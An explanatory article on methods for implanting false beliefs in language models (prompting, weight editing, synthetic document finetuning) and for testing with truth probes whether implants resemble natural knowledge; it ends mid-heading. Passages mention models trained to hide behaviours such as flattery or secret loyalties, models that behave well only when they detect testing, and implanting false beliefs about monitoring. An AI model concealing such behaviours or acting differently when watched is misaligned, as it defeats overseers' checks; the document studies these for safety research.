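# Judging whether implanted knowledge is represented like naturally learned knowledge

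## What implanted knowledge is and what "represented alike" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that gets most of its information about the world from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Its natural knowledge is what it learns in this phase. Implanted knowledge is a claim that researchers deliberately put into a trained model by stating it in the prompt, editing the network's weights, or training the model further on text that presupposes the claim. The claim is often false, and when the implant works, the model answers questions, writes code and gives advice as if it were true.

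We can also ask whether the network represents an implanted claim in the same way as its natural knowledge. This is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people can mean at least three different things by the question.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The standard temperature is 350°F. Later studies reused this claim, and it is a good running example because readers know roughly what an oven does and the model has certainly encountered the correct temperature many times.

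### Activations and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so it accumulates information through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

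An activation is the vector that a layer holds at one token, often written h(ℓ, j) for layer ℓ and token position j. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a twenty-token question about cakes produces 1,600 activations. Some of these activations carry the information that makes "350" the most likely continuation. The model computes them from the text using its weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

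Reading an activation means recording it while the model runs and computing something from it. For example, a truth probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones. A linear truth probe computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, where h is the activation, and outputs "true" if the sum is positive. Other tools translate an activation into words by finding which output tokens it corresponds to.

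Changing an activation h means overwriting it, or adding a chosen vector v to it so that h becomes h + αv, and then running the rest of the network. Adding a vector is called steering, and α sets its strength. Reading an activation shows only that some information is present there. If changing the activation alters the answer, the activation also has some influence on the answer.

### Three ways to implant a claim

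Prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher writes a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation, asserting that professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F. When a user asks about a sponge cake, attention carries information from the prompt's tokens into the tokens of the answer. The claim is lost when the prompt is removed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make prompting as effective as possible. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 maximally convincing system prompts and kept the one that did best when the prompted model had to choose between a true and a false account. Pasting in a description of the false world worked less well.

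Mechanistic editing directly changes the weights thought to store one fact. The best-known methods are ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit. The researcher writes the edit as a subject with an old and a new object. For example, the subject could be the optimal temperature for baking a cake, with 350°F as the old object and 450°F as the new one. The method then goes through three steps.

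1. It runs causal tracing, a search for the layer whose activations matter most for retrieving the existing fact.
2. It collects the activations at that layer for the subject, the old object and the new one.
3. It computes a small change Δ to one weight matrix W in that layer's MLP.

The last step treats the matrix W as a lookup table. The activation for the subject is a key k, and the product Wk is the value the table returns. The edit is a Δ chosen so that (W + Δ)k gives the value that leads to "450". AlphaEdit also requires that ΔK = 0, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of other text (here, 20,000 Wikipedia passages). For those keys, (W + Δ)K = WK, so the table returns the same values as before.

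This works well for one short sentence, but a fuller story about baking has to be inserted as many separate edits, which caused problems for Slocum and colleagues. AlphaEdit uses the activation at the subject's last token as its key, but that activation also contains information about the sentence up to that point. With a wordy sentence, the edit attaches the new value to the wording as well as to the subject.

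Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model further on many machine-written documents that treat the chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues use the following recipe.

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. In the cake version, bakers preheat to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter.
2. Derive a list of key facts from it. For each one, have a language model brainstorm the types of document that might mention the fact, and then ideas for particular documents of each type.
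3. Generate several documents from each idea, then have the language model criticise and rewrite each one so that it agrees with the universe context.
4. Train the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

The usual training set for a single claim is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues also put a short fixed tag at the start of every document, left the tag out of the training loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. They found that documents have to agree with the universe context and state it clearly, but that realism matters little. A wide variety of documents helps the model use the claim in indirectly related reasoning.

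The effects of SDF depend on when the training happens. Most researchers apply it to a finished chat model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, compared that practice with training the earlier, pretrained-only checkpoint on the same documents and then adding the resulting weight change to the finished model. Both methods installed the target beliefs strongly, but the usual practice caused much more of what they call reality drift, in which a model starts to treat unrelated fictional things as real. After SDF on the finished Qwen3-14B, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real. The figure was 18% with the transplanted change and 3% in the untouched model. Two models can therefore hold the same implanted belief about equally firmly but differ considerably in their unrelated beliefs.

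Some methods combine training with prompting. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a tag. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as part of its existing knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, 86% of answers followed the fact without mentioning the prompt after training on ten thousand facts, compared with 9% for the original model.

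### Why people implant claims

Some of the reasons for implanting knowledge are practical. Wang and colleagues list several, such as overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with harmless errors, or giving a misaligned model false beliefs about how closely its developers monitor it. Sutradhar and Roger start from the problem that a model may behave well in a safety test only because it can tell it is being tested. An evaluator might therefore want the model to falsely believe that nobody is testing it.

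The reason for implanting knowledge that bears most on internal form is that the researcher knows what was implanted, and can use it to check whether a tool for reading beliefs gets them right. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of what it holds true. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each have one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which the model does not disclose when asked. They then measured how often an automated investigator found the behaviour using various tools.

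All of this assumes that implanted knowledge resembles naturally learned knowledge closely enough for results about one to apply to the other. Suppose an engineer builds a detector for claims that a model holds true, and it works perfectly on the model with the 450°F implant. If the detector is responding to some trace left by the synthetic documents, it will be useless on a model that learned its errors from the web.

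Narrow finetuning can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how finetuning changed models' activations on the first few tokens of random web text. For a small model trained on false cake-baking facts, the difference translated into tokens such as "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a cake-baking method. They warn that narrowly finetuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquired their properties through broader training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the implanted knowledge less well.

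*AuditBench* provides a second piece of evidence. On SDF models with the milder form of training against confession, tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Both groups of models had implanted behaviours rather than implanted facts, so the result is not direct evidence about natural knowledge. But if a tool's success does not carry over from one kind of implant to another, it would be rash to assume that it carries over to knowledge that was not implanted.

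### Three meanings of "represented alike"

When someone reports that a model represents the 450°F claim like natural knowledge, they could be asserting any of the following.

1. Treated as true: the model acts on the claim wherever a natural fact would make a difference, including when someone challenges it.
2. Read alike by a tool: a particular instrument, such as a given truth probe, responds to the implant as it responds to natural facts.
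3. Indistinguishable: no signal inside the model separates implants from natural facts.

A signal that marks implants as a group, whatever they are about, would count against indistinguishability. Differences due to subject would not, since the activations for a sentence about cakes will always differ from those for a sentence about the boiling point of water. Finding one group-wide signal would refute indistinguishability, but no finite search can prove that none exists, so researchers test weaker versions of the claim. Slocum and colleagues test whether implants are "linearly indiscriminable" from true statements by looking for a direction that separates the two in the activations of one layer.

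If implanted and naturally learned knowledge were indistinguishable in every respect inside the network, the model would behave the same way with both and every tool would give the same readings for both, since behaviour and readings derive from what is inside the network. Matching behaviour and readings do not imply that the two kinds of knowledge are indistinguishable.

A model could treat the cake claim as true while a tool reads it as false. For example, a persuasive system prompt could make every recipe the model writes call for 450°F, but results from Sutradhar and Roger suggest that something inside the model might still register the claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into output words, and counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The count rose well above its normal level in the original Qwen3-8B with a false fact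 in its prompt, but not in a model with SDF on the same fact. The demonstration is imperfect because the original model seldom presented the prompted fact as its own knowledge, and for this measurement it was processing text that another model had written. However, they found much the same when they looked at the prompt alone.

However, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified most prompted claims as true in a larger Llama model. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models and prompts differ. But "read alike" means little unless one specifies the tool used for the reading.

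A favourable reading from one tool also doesn't make the implant indistinguishable from natural knowledge. Suppose a truth probe trained on unrelated facts classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false. (This result is hypothetical for cakes. The pattern held for most claims but was weaker for blatant falsehoods, such as the cake claim.) Another probe might still find a direction that exposes the implant. Slocum and colleagues trained adversarial probes on examples that included implanted claims, and these probes identified most of the implants. The baking trace on unrelated text would also expose the implant, at least to someone who has the original model for comparison.

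Such a signal need not mean that the model treats the claim as false. The synthetic documents contain many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their adversarial probe relied on this difference. A model could treat 450°F as true in every respect while its representation of the claim still reflects the odd prose it learned from.

### Why the right answers settle none of this

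If the model answers 450°F when asked for an oven temperature, that is weak evidence that it at least treats the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false account was true. It scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Someone who had seen only the first set of answers could not have told whether the model was pretending or actually treated the account as true.

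Answers also vary with the setting. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but rejected it when they showed it the true and false accounts side by side. Under a loose definition of belief, such as their "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", a single context is not enough to decide whether the model believes the cube law.

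The model's answers are even weaker evidence for the two claims about internals, because many different internal states lead to the same next token. The model can produce "450" because of a sentence in its prompt, an edit to one matrix in one layer, or slight changes spread across the whole network.

Training can make depth of belief even harder to measure. Sutradhar and Roger measured it by how often their model named the prompt as the source of a tagged fact. They then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever naming the prompt as its source. The model named the prompt less often afterwards, but they say the measure also became harder to trust.

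*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't simply assume SDF has implanted a belief and go on to test their tools. Checking whether finetuning has instilled a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking whether an unmodified model holds one, and the same doubts about role-play and context apply to both. Researchers know which documents they trained the model on, but they still have to find out what the model learned from them.

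## Setting up a fair comparison between implanted and natural facts

Suppose a researcher implants the 450°F cake claim and finds that the model's activations on it differ from its activations on the boiling point of water. The difference could arise because the cake claim is false, because the model learned it recently, because it came from 40,000 machine-written documents, or because the pretraining data often contradicted it. To separate these causes, the researcher needs comparison facts that differ from the implant in one respect at a time.

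### Crossing truth with training

The basic design crosses two properties of a claim: whether it is true, and whether researchers implanted it.

| | Implanted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | True implant: a true claim taught with the same recipe as the false one | Natural truth: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| **False** | False implant: "Cakes bake at 450°F" | Rejected falsehood: "Water boils at 50°C at sea level" |

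Many informal comparisons use only false implants and natural truths, which mixes up the effect of falsity with the effect of training. The true implant, or true-implant control, separates them. If s is the average score that some tool gives to a group of claims, then

s(false implant) − s(natural truth) = [s(false implant) − s(true implant)] + [s(true implant) − s(natural truth)].

The gap between natural truths and false implants combines the effects of training and falsity. True implants help separate the two because they are trained in the same way as false implants but are true, like the natural facts. Suppose a truth probe scores natural truths at 0.95, true implants at 0.85 and false implants at 0.80. Of the total gap of 0.15, training accounts for 0.10 (natural truths minus true implants) and falsity for 0.05 (true implants minus false implants).

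Falsehoods that the model rejects are needed to measure how far apart the probe normally scores true and false statements. If true statements score 0.95 and rejected falsehoods score 0.10, the usual difference is 0.85, so a gap of 0.05 between natural and implanted facts is small. If rejected falsehoods score 0.90, the probe hardly responds to truth and is not worth using.

When a false fact is successfully implanted, the model accepts it. A misconception that the model picked up from the web and accepts is therefore a closer natural counterpart than a falsehood it rejects. But researchers would first have to find such misconceptions and confirm that the model holds them.

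Slocum and colleagues used this design for their adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and set aside 20 facts that they did not implant. They wanted a probe that responds to falsity rather than to synthetic text or the order of training. A probe trained without the true implants detected more of the false ones, so it was partly detecting a trace left by the implantation.

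Another of their experiments shows how misleading the false half of the design can be by itself. They told finetuned models that the models had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some models named the implant, but they named it about as often when asked for something *true* they had recently learned. The training had made the topic more salient, so the models were more likely to mention it whatever the question. With only the first question, their answers would have looked like hidden disbelief.

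### Prior plausibility

Some false claims are much easier to implant than others. Slocum and colleagues sort the claims they implant into four categories by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicts them.

- After knowledge cutoff: an event later than the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Nothing in pretraining contradicts it.
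- Before knowledge cutoff: a false version of a recent event, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Some training text contradicts it, but basic knowledge of the world does not.
- Subtle: a technical falsehood that sounds right, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious: a claim that conflicts with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The cake claim is of this kind.

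The mix of categories a study tests can determine its result. Implanted facts will probably look natural if the study tests only claims about events after the cutoff, but probably won't if it tests only egregious claims.

True claims also tend to be more plausible than false ones, so a gap between true and false implants may only reflect how surprising the claims were. In Slocum and colleagues' after-cutoff category, however, the false version was often more plausible. They picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version said that the event had not happened. The model often favored the false version before any facts were implanted.

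A fair comparison controls for plausibility by measuring it before training and matching claims on it. The same researchers tried two measures on 24 false claims. Asking the original model to rate each claim from 1 to 10 predicted the implant's success rather poorly. Giving it multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability it assigned to the false option worked much better. On most of their tests, that probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well the implants took (r² near 0.6). This measure takes little compute and works equally well on the true claims that serve as controls.

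### Recency and amount of training

A model learns implanted facts after natural ones, and its activations can reveal the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, with random strings in place of the names so the model could not draw on its pretraining. They then asked the model about each string in a new way and averaged the activations for each dataset. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages followed the exact order of training.

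Linear probes could also detect the training order for individual people. On names they had not seen, the probes distinguished the first dataset from the last with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy was about 85% on Llama-3.1-8B finetuned with LoRA, which most SDF studies use and which saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. After 30 further passes over all six datasets shuffled together, probes could still detect the original order with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

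The signal depends on more than when the model first learned something. Training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further towards the "recent" end, and returning to an old dataset moved that dataset towards the same end. An SDF implant is both recent and intensively trained, so a probe that separates implants from natural facts might be detecting either property. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence, but they don't know what the signal consists of.

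This problem is easy to control for. Shuffling all six datasets together from the start left the probes no better than chance. A researcher should therefore teach the true and false implants in a single run with the documents mixed. Teaching the false claims first and the true controls afterwards would bring the problem back.

Shuffling makes implanted facts comparable with each other but not with natural truths, which the model still learned earlier. No experimental design can remove that difference, and its size is hard to guess. The experiments compared one stage of finetuning with another, not finetuning with pretraining, and used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

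### Synthetic wording

If the same pipeline writes the documents for true and false implants, both sets will have similar format and phrasing. A tool that responds to these features will score true and false implants alike, which will show the researcher that it is responding to the training.

Wording that correlates with falsity is a harder problem. A language model asked to present 450°F as standard practice may well call it surprising or counterintuitive, but it has no reason to say so about 350°F. The adversarial probe's training examples included true implants, but Slocum and colleagues still suspected it of relying on words of surprise, so this control did not rule out the problem. They advise making sure that the generator doesn't describe the claim as unexpected. Researchers could also count such words in both sets of documents and rewrite the documents until the rates match.

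### Frequency, and what the model already half knew

People write about some natural facts far more often than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activations linearly encode how often a subject and an object occur together. If an implanted fact appears in 40,000 documents and the natural fact it is compared with appears on a few dozen web pages, a probe could separate them by frequency alone.

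It is probably better to match implanted and natural facts on how often texts state the particular association than on how famous the subject is. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 entries from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue that gives each sign or symptom a code ("ataxia" is HP:0001251). They recorded how many passes through the data the model needed to get each code right. How often the medical term appears in research articles made no significant difference once they allowed for other predictors, but the frequency of the code did, as did the number of times curators had linked the term to a disease.

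The strongest predictor of learning was whether the model already had latent knowledge of a fact, meaning that the fact was present in the weights but not reliably retrievable. To test for this before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers per term with some randomness and counted the fact as latent if at least one was correct. The model learned latent facts after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. By the end of 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. Averaged over training, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a latent fact as one of the others at any given point, though this ratio changed as training went on.

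This complicates the true-implant control. The obvious true counterpart to the cake claim is 350°F, but the model already knew that. If the implanted truth looks natural, the model's earlier learning may be the reason. True claims that are new to the model, such as real events after its cutoff, are better for showing what SDF does to new information. Familiar truths are still useful for showing what heavy repetition does to old information. Sutradhar and Roger store a matching true fact beside each of the 10,280 false ones in their bank. A researcher with such a bank could sample 50 answers per fact from the untouched model and sort the pairs by whether it already knew the true fact.

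### Natural facts can move too

These controls assume that natural facts stay as they were while researchers implant something else. In practice, SDF can shift them.

Nutter and colleagues measure this with a real-or-fictional entity test, which produced the reality drift figures for the Tyrell Corporation. They ask the model questions such as "Is the Tyrell Corporation real or fictional?", begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. This gives each entity e a score b(e) between 0 and 1. Separation is the average of b over real entities minus its average over unreal ones, and reality drift is the separation lost through training. They test 50 real entities, 49 from well-known fiction, and 47 that they made up and checked against the web, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

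Sutradhar and Roger repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with 24 invented entities, each paired with a real one of the same type, such as a made-up mineral with a real mineral. They averaged the results over 25 models, each trained with SDF on a single false fact. Separation on the invented entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620, and the 95% intervals (0.848 to 0.995 before, 0.534 to 0.705 after) do not overlap. It fell because the average probability that an invented entity is real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while real entities barely changed. Separation on well-known fiction fell less, from 0.992 to 0.925.

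Nutter and colleagues found a different pattern of the same kind of damage when they trained truth probes on an unmodified Qwen3-14B and applied them to models trained with SDF to have hidden behaviours. The probability that real entities are real fell from 76% to 60%, while the figure for made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%. If natural truths are the reference, an implanted fact could therefore match them because SDF has lowered their scores.

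The usual check on a probe could miss this. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. The Qwen probe kept an AUC of about 0.97 or more in each finetuned model on ordinary true and false statements like those in its training set, but its average AUC on real versus unreal entities fell from 0.84 to 0.65. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, that average fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

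The researcher should run every tool on natural truths and rejected falsehoods in both the original and the finetuned model. If the gap between truths and falsehoods has collapsed in the finetuned model, a finding that implants look like natural truths means little, because nearly every statement will look like one. It can also help to refit the tool on the finetuned model, as Sutradhar and Roger did with their Jacobian lens.

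Some of the drift is avoidable. In experiments by Nutter and colleagues, putting a fixed tag at the start of each document cut average belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28%. They also trained a pretrained-only model on a mixture of synthetic and ordinary documents, followed by chat training. A comparison model received the same training, but with ordinary text in place of every synthetic document. The model with the implant believed in made-up entities only 5 points more than the comparison model, so learning new claims need not make a model credulous in general. The comparison model is also a useful control because it shows what further training does without an implant.

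### The natural baseline

Even with well-chosen facts, a score for how similar an implanted fact is to a natural one can only be interpreted by comparing it with the natural baseline, which is the score natural facts typically get with each other. Suppose an implanted fact scores 0.70 with a natural fact, on a scale where 1 means identical. The implanted fact is an outlier if the natural baseline is 0.95, but ordinary if the baseline is 0.68.

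The test compares the implant with 20 natural facts that match it in plausibility, frequency and sentence form. Each natural fact's score is its average similarity to the other 19, and the implant's score is its average similarity to all 20. If the implant were just another natural fact, it would have the lowest of the 21 scores with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%. With fewer than 19 natural facts, even the lowest score would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

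A normal score on one measure doesn't prove that two groups of facts are represented alike. In a version of the training-order experiment with two datasets, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared activations by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Activations from the early dataset were usually more similar to those from the late dataset than the late ones were to each other. Although the early facts didn't stand out by this measure, linear probes could still tell the two datasets apart.

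### Why finding no difference is not enough

Studies of implanted knowledge often have few implants of each type. Slocum and colleagues had five before-cutoff claims among the 20 false implants in their adversarial test. If a detector missed all five implants in a category, that would be weak evidence that such implants are undetectable.

Let p be the true rate at which the detector catches implants of this kind. If the implants are independent, it misses all five with probability (1 − p)⁵. The one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

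p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

A detector that catches 45% of implanted facts would still miss five in a row about one time in twenty. If it misses 20 out of 20, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate drops to about 14%, and getting that bound below 5% takes 59 misses in a row. Asking a hundred questions about a single implanted fact, such as one about cakes, does not help much because they all test the same implant.

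Someone who wants to claim that implanted and natural facts are alike should set an equivalence margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore for the purpose at hand. For a detector, the margin could be ten percentage points above its false alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of natural truths, the upper bound on its detection rate for implants must be below 15%. Meeting that requirement takes at least 19 implants with none detected, even if we treat the 5% as exactly known.

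For tools that give a continuous score, let d be the true difference between the average scores of implants and natural facts, and let δ be the margin. An ordinary significance test is used to rule out d = 0, while an equivalence test is used to rule out both d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ. At the 5% level, the equivalence test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for d lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across facts and the margin is also 0.10. With five implants and five natural facts, the interval extends about 0.12 to either side of the observed difference, so the study could not establish equivalence even if the two averages were identical. With 20 of each, the interval extends about 0.05 to either side, so the study could establish equivalence if the observed difference were no more than 0.04.

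The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to cover the observed difference. It is sensible to set the margin relative to the gap between natural truths and rejected falsehoods. If the tool places these 0.85 apart, a margin of 0.10 allows implants to differ from natural facts by about an eighth of the gap. If they are only 0.15 apart, the same margin allows a difference of two-thirds of the gap, so an implant could pass while being closer to the rejected falsehoods than to the natural truths.

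## Applying a truth probe trained on other facts

The simplest internal test is to train a truth probe on statements unrelated to the implant, then run it on the implanted statements. If a probe trained on cities and Spanish vocabulary classifies "Cakes bake at 450°F" as true in the finetuned model, the cake claim shares some internal feature with the model's natural knowledge, though it is much harder to establish that this feature is truth.

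### Building the probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction in activation space that separates true from false statements across unrelated subjects. They used short statements about undisputed facts, such as which country a city is in. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

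To use such a probe on an implant, a researcher goes through five steps.

1. Collect at least a few hundred statements, half of them true, on subjects far from the implant.
2. Run each one through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token. Most researchers use the last token, because attention lets it draw on the whole statement.
3. Fit the probe to these activations.
4. Test it on subjects and sentence forms that were not in the training set.
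5. Apply it to the implanted claim and to the claim it replaced.

There are two common ways to do the fitting. A logistic probe outputs

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the activation and μ is the average activation over the training statements. The fitting procedure chooses the direction w that minimises

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

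A difference-of-means probe needs only averages. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the probe outputs σ(θ · (h − μ)).

Logistic regression and difference-of-means probes classify about equally well in larger models but can point in different directions. If another feature overlaps with truth in the training data, logistic regression adjusts the probe's direction to cancel that feature's interference, which can move it away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations usually changed the model's true-or-false answers more than adding the logistic regression direction did.

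Step 4 matters because a probe can score well without detecting truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities and countries in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But at layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements, labelling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, for example. They were probably responding to whether the city and the country go together. The error disappeared in the middle layers, so a researcher should check negations at the same layer the test will use.

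Because finetuning can shift the truth direction, the researcher should refit the probe on the finetuned model and repeat the held-out check there.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has just two numbers. Two true statements give (3.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and two false ones give (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Then μ⁺ = (3, 2), μ⁻ = (1, 1), θ = (2, 1) and μ = (2, 1.5).

After SDF, "Cakes bake at 450°F" gives the activation (2.6, 1.8). Subtracting μ leaves (0.6, 0.3), and the product with θ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5. Since σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, the probe classifies the claim as true. "Cakes bake at 350°F" gives (1.7, 1.6), for which the product is −0.5 and the probability is about 0.38, so the probe classifies it as false. The implant passes if the probe classifies both claims the opposite way on the untouched model.

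Testing both claims matters, because the pair can come out in four ways.

| 450°F | 350°F | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | The implant has replaced the original fact, as far as this probe can tell |
| True | True | The model has added the implant without giving up the original, or the probe's cutoff is too low for this subject |
| False | True | The original fact still holds |
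| False | False | The probe's cutoff is too high for this subject, or SDF has unsettled both claims |

### The standard-probe experiment

Slocum and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, implanting them one at a time. Nine of the claims were egregious, and five came from each of the other three plausibility categories. They fitted logistic probes to the edited model's activations at layer 35 of 80.

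The training set contained 200 true and false statements made from DBpedia, a database that assigns real-world entities to 14 categories. Each statement was a short chat in which the user described an entity, such as a defunct Colombian airline, and offered two categories, and the assistant picked one. A statement counted as true if the assistant picked the right category. The probes took the activation at the last token of the answer as input. They also generalised well to simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection.

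For each implant, the researchers took 40 multiple-choice questions with one option that matched the implant and one that matched the original fact. Filling in each answer in turn gave two statements per question. They defined the implanted belief rate as the share of questions on which the probe gets both statements backwards:

rate = (1/n) Σ 1[p(implant) > ½ and p(original) < ½].

This measure is strict because only the first row of the table above counts toward the score, but a probe that guessed at random on every statement would still score 25%.

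Both SDF and prompting gave high rates in most categories, but not for egregious claims such as the 450°F one. Slocum and colleagues do not count mechanistic editing as passing. Implanting may contribute little to a high rate for events after the knowledge cutoff, since the original model often favoured the false version already.

The result also depends on the format. The researchers wrote 40 ordinary chats per claim in which the assistant asserts the implant and 40 in which it asserts the truth, and applied the same probes. The rates for prompting and SDF were moderate. The unedited model also scored high, which is more worrying because nothing had been implanted in it. The researchers suspect that probes trained on multiple-choice items don't transfer well to free-form chat. If so, the chat result is weak evidence about the implants either way, and the multiple-choice result holds for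 statements that closely resemble the probe's training data.

### Why merely prompted claims pass

Prompting passes this test, but behavioural tests by Slocum and colleagues make it hard to accept that prompted models believe the implanted claims. In a summary of their work, the researchers write that a high probe error rate on implanted claims suggests that the model genuinely believes them. Yet when a second model argued against the implanted claim over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while SDF models mostly defended it. The researchers conclude that prompting leaves the underlying belief unchanged. If they are right, a truth probe can indicate a belief that the model doesn't hold in any lasting sense.

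A likely explanation is that the probe responds to what counts as true in the current text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using yes/no questions, each answered both ways. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a couple of examples of reversed answers, wrong answers to basic science questions scored as more factual than right ones.

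This could have meant only that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. So they added opposite-day examples to the training set and refitted the direction so that it stayed correct under that instruction. It still flipped in other conversations. After a role-play in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god, false answers about the topics of the conversation scored as factual, while the scores of answers to general science questions hardly changed. Replaying a script that the model hadn't written had the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

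A persuasive system prompt about baking is more like the replayed script than the story, so it would very likely change the probe's reading on cake temperatures.

The same reading means somewhat more after SDF. The test question lists both temperatures without endorsing either, and there is no system prompt supporting 450°F, so the preference must come from the weights. Slocum and colleagues also repeated the probe test with a system prompt telling the model that it had been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles. The implanted belief rate fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. Running the probe with and without such a challenge adds little work and separates the two methods better than the standard reading does.

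### Readings on neighbouring claims

A person who learned that cakes bake at 450°F would also change their mind about a few related claims. One can apply the probe to those claims and check whether its outputs for them also change when the fact is implanted.

One researcher applied difference-of-means probes trained on Spanish translations to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The implants were the cake claim, a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet, and the claim that arithmetic results depend on where you are. Each implant had 20 neighbouring statements that it should make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated controls.

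In the smaller model, the probe's average probability for the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average for its neighbours rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its neighbours did not rise. The change to the arithmetic claim did spread in the larger model. The claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, its neighbours rose by 0.16, and their negations fell by 0.26. Changes spread more widely in the smaller model, but the probabilities for unrelated controls also shifted.

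The larger model's cake result doesn't establish that the implantation was shallow. The sets of statements are small, and nobody measured how far neighbouring claims move when a model of this size learns a comparable fact from ordinary text. Those claims might not move much then either.

The gap between plainly true and plainly false statements also shrank in the larger model, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 depending on the implant, even with refitted probes. Finetuning on ordinary dialogue did not change the gap, but finetuning on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so training on falsehoods is not the only possible cause.

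### Truth, or something that goes with truth

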